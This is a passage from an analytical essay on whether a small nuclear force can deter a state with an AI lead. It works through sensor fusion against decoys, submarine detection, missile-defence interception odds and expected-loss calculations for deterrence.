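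Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further. He argues, in Fearon's summary in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that with enough decoys and too little information, combining data from many sensors becomes too complex a problem for any computer to solve, however intelligent the AI. Winter-Levy doubts that the limit is that firm. Proofs of this kind usually show that no method can solve every large case, whereas the leader needs only a good enough answer to one case, possibly a small one. Finding ten launchers with few decoys might not be complex enough for Geist's limit to apply. To gain that protection, the newcomer would have to add decoys and false signals before the leader attacked.

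Slow, deep submarines are still difficult to find from space. Pimpale expects that in some conditions radar satellites will detect submarines' surface wakes. Fetter and Sankaran reply that even a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of only 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if the attacker already knew where to look. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves. This concealment helps a new nuclear state only if it can get a submarine out to sea without being followed.

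### Missile defence against a few missiles

The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. If interceptors fail independently, four fired at one missile would stop it about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). The 44 interceptors are enough to fire four at each of 11 missiles, and would stop all 11 about 63 percent of the time.

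Those calculations probably overstate the defence's chances, because a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the other three as well. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) studied attacks on the United States by one North Korean missile and by ten, allowing for countermeasures. It concluded that American defences had a low capability and that this would probably still be true 15 years later. Lalwani is more optimistic about a lone missile and thinks the defences would probably stop it. The physicists' forecast predates the rapid AI progress of 2026, but their point about decoys would still apply to a defence improved by AI.

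Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. But at any given moment, most of them would be too far away to reach it. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls the share in position the absentee ratio. If that share were, for illustration, one in 500, the leader would need 5,000 interceptors in orbit to meet ten missiles launched together, and 50,000 to meet a hundred. Pimpale imagines about 100,000, which would be enough for either. The FPRI study predicts that such a system would be expensive, brittle and easy to get around. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could bypass a missile shield, but a newcomer would need years to copy it.

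### The chance that one missile gets through

Suppose each missile has a chance s of surviving the first strike and being launched, and the defence has a chance p of stopping it after that. If the missiles' fates are independent, the chance that at least one of n missiles arrives is

1 − (1 − s × (1 − p))ⁿ

If each missile has a 10 percent chance of surviving the first strike (s = 0.1) and each survivor has an 80 percent chance of being intercepted (p = 0.8), each missile has a 2 percent chance of arriving. The chance that at least one arrives is 33 percent for a force of 20 missiles and 87 percent for a force of 100.

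The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. A single breakthrough, such as stolen movement orders or a new sensor, might reveal every launcher at once. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a breakthrough that leaves no surviving missiles, and that otherwise s is 0.2. Each missile's average chance of survival is still 0.1, but extra missiles now help much less. The last column assumes the owner splits its missiles equally between two kinds of launcher, such as trucks and submarines, and that the leader needs a separate breakthrough for each.

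| Missiles | Independent fates | One breakthrough can expose all | Two kinds of launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 54% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 68% |

With only one kind of launcher, the chance that at least one missile gets through cannot exceed 50 percent, however many missiles there are. Adding a second kind raises that chance by 19 percentage points for a force of 100 missiles but by only three for a force of 20, so a very small force would gain more from hiding its missiles better. If no breakthrough exposed all 20 missiles, raising s from 0.1 to 0.3 would increase the chance from 33 to 71 percent, about the same gain as building 40 more missiles.

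### How small a chance deters

A single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society. Whether a one-in-three chance of such a strike would deter an AI-leading power depends on what that power hoped to gain and whether it believed the weaker government would order retaliation.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the leader counts the loss of one city as $10 trillion and values control of the smaller country at $2 trillion. With 20 missiles, an average of 0.4 would arrive, for an expected loss of $4 trillion. If there is an even chance that the smaller country's government orders a launch, the expected loss falls to $2 trillion, which equals the value of control. Ten missiles would then be too few to deter the leader, and 100 would be more than enough.

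The possible breakthrough does not change the average number of missiles that arrive. It matters more to a leader that dreads losing even one city, because it improves the leader's chance of escaping unharmed. It matters most if the leader can tell whether the breakthrough has worked. The leader could then strike without facing retaliation if it had found every launcher, or wait and try again if it had not.

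The Cuban missile crisis (1962) gives some support to the idea that a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, which had at most a few dozen long-range missiles. President Kennedy still chose a blockade over an attack on Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that any real political leader would see a decision that led to the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. But the Soviet Union also had bombers and could have destroyed much of Western Europe, so Kennedy had more to fear than a leader facing a newcomer's twenty missiles would.

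The leader could not rehearse its attack, as Fearon stressed. Lalwani adds that it could not be certain it had found every weapon unless it was also certain it had seen through every countermeasure. In *The End of MAD?*, which introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, Glaser (2025) concludes that the United States has a poor and worsening chance of escaping serious retaliation.

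However, Glaser's conclusion is about major powers, whose large forces would have far more weapons left after a strike that destroyed the same share of them. A strike on a large arsenal is also less certain to succeed because attacks on silos, trucks, submarines and the command system all have to work together. Against a newcomer with one kind of launcher and a few command posts, the leader would have fewer kinds of target to destroy. Its planners could not promise success in either case, but they could be much more confident against the newcomer.
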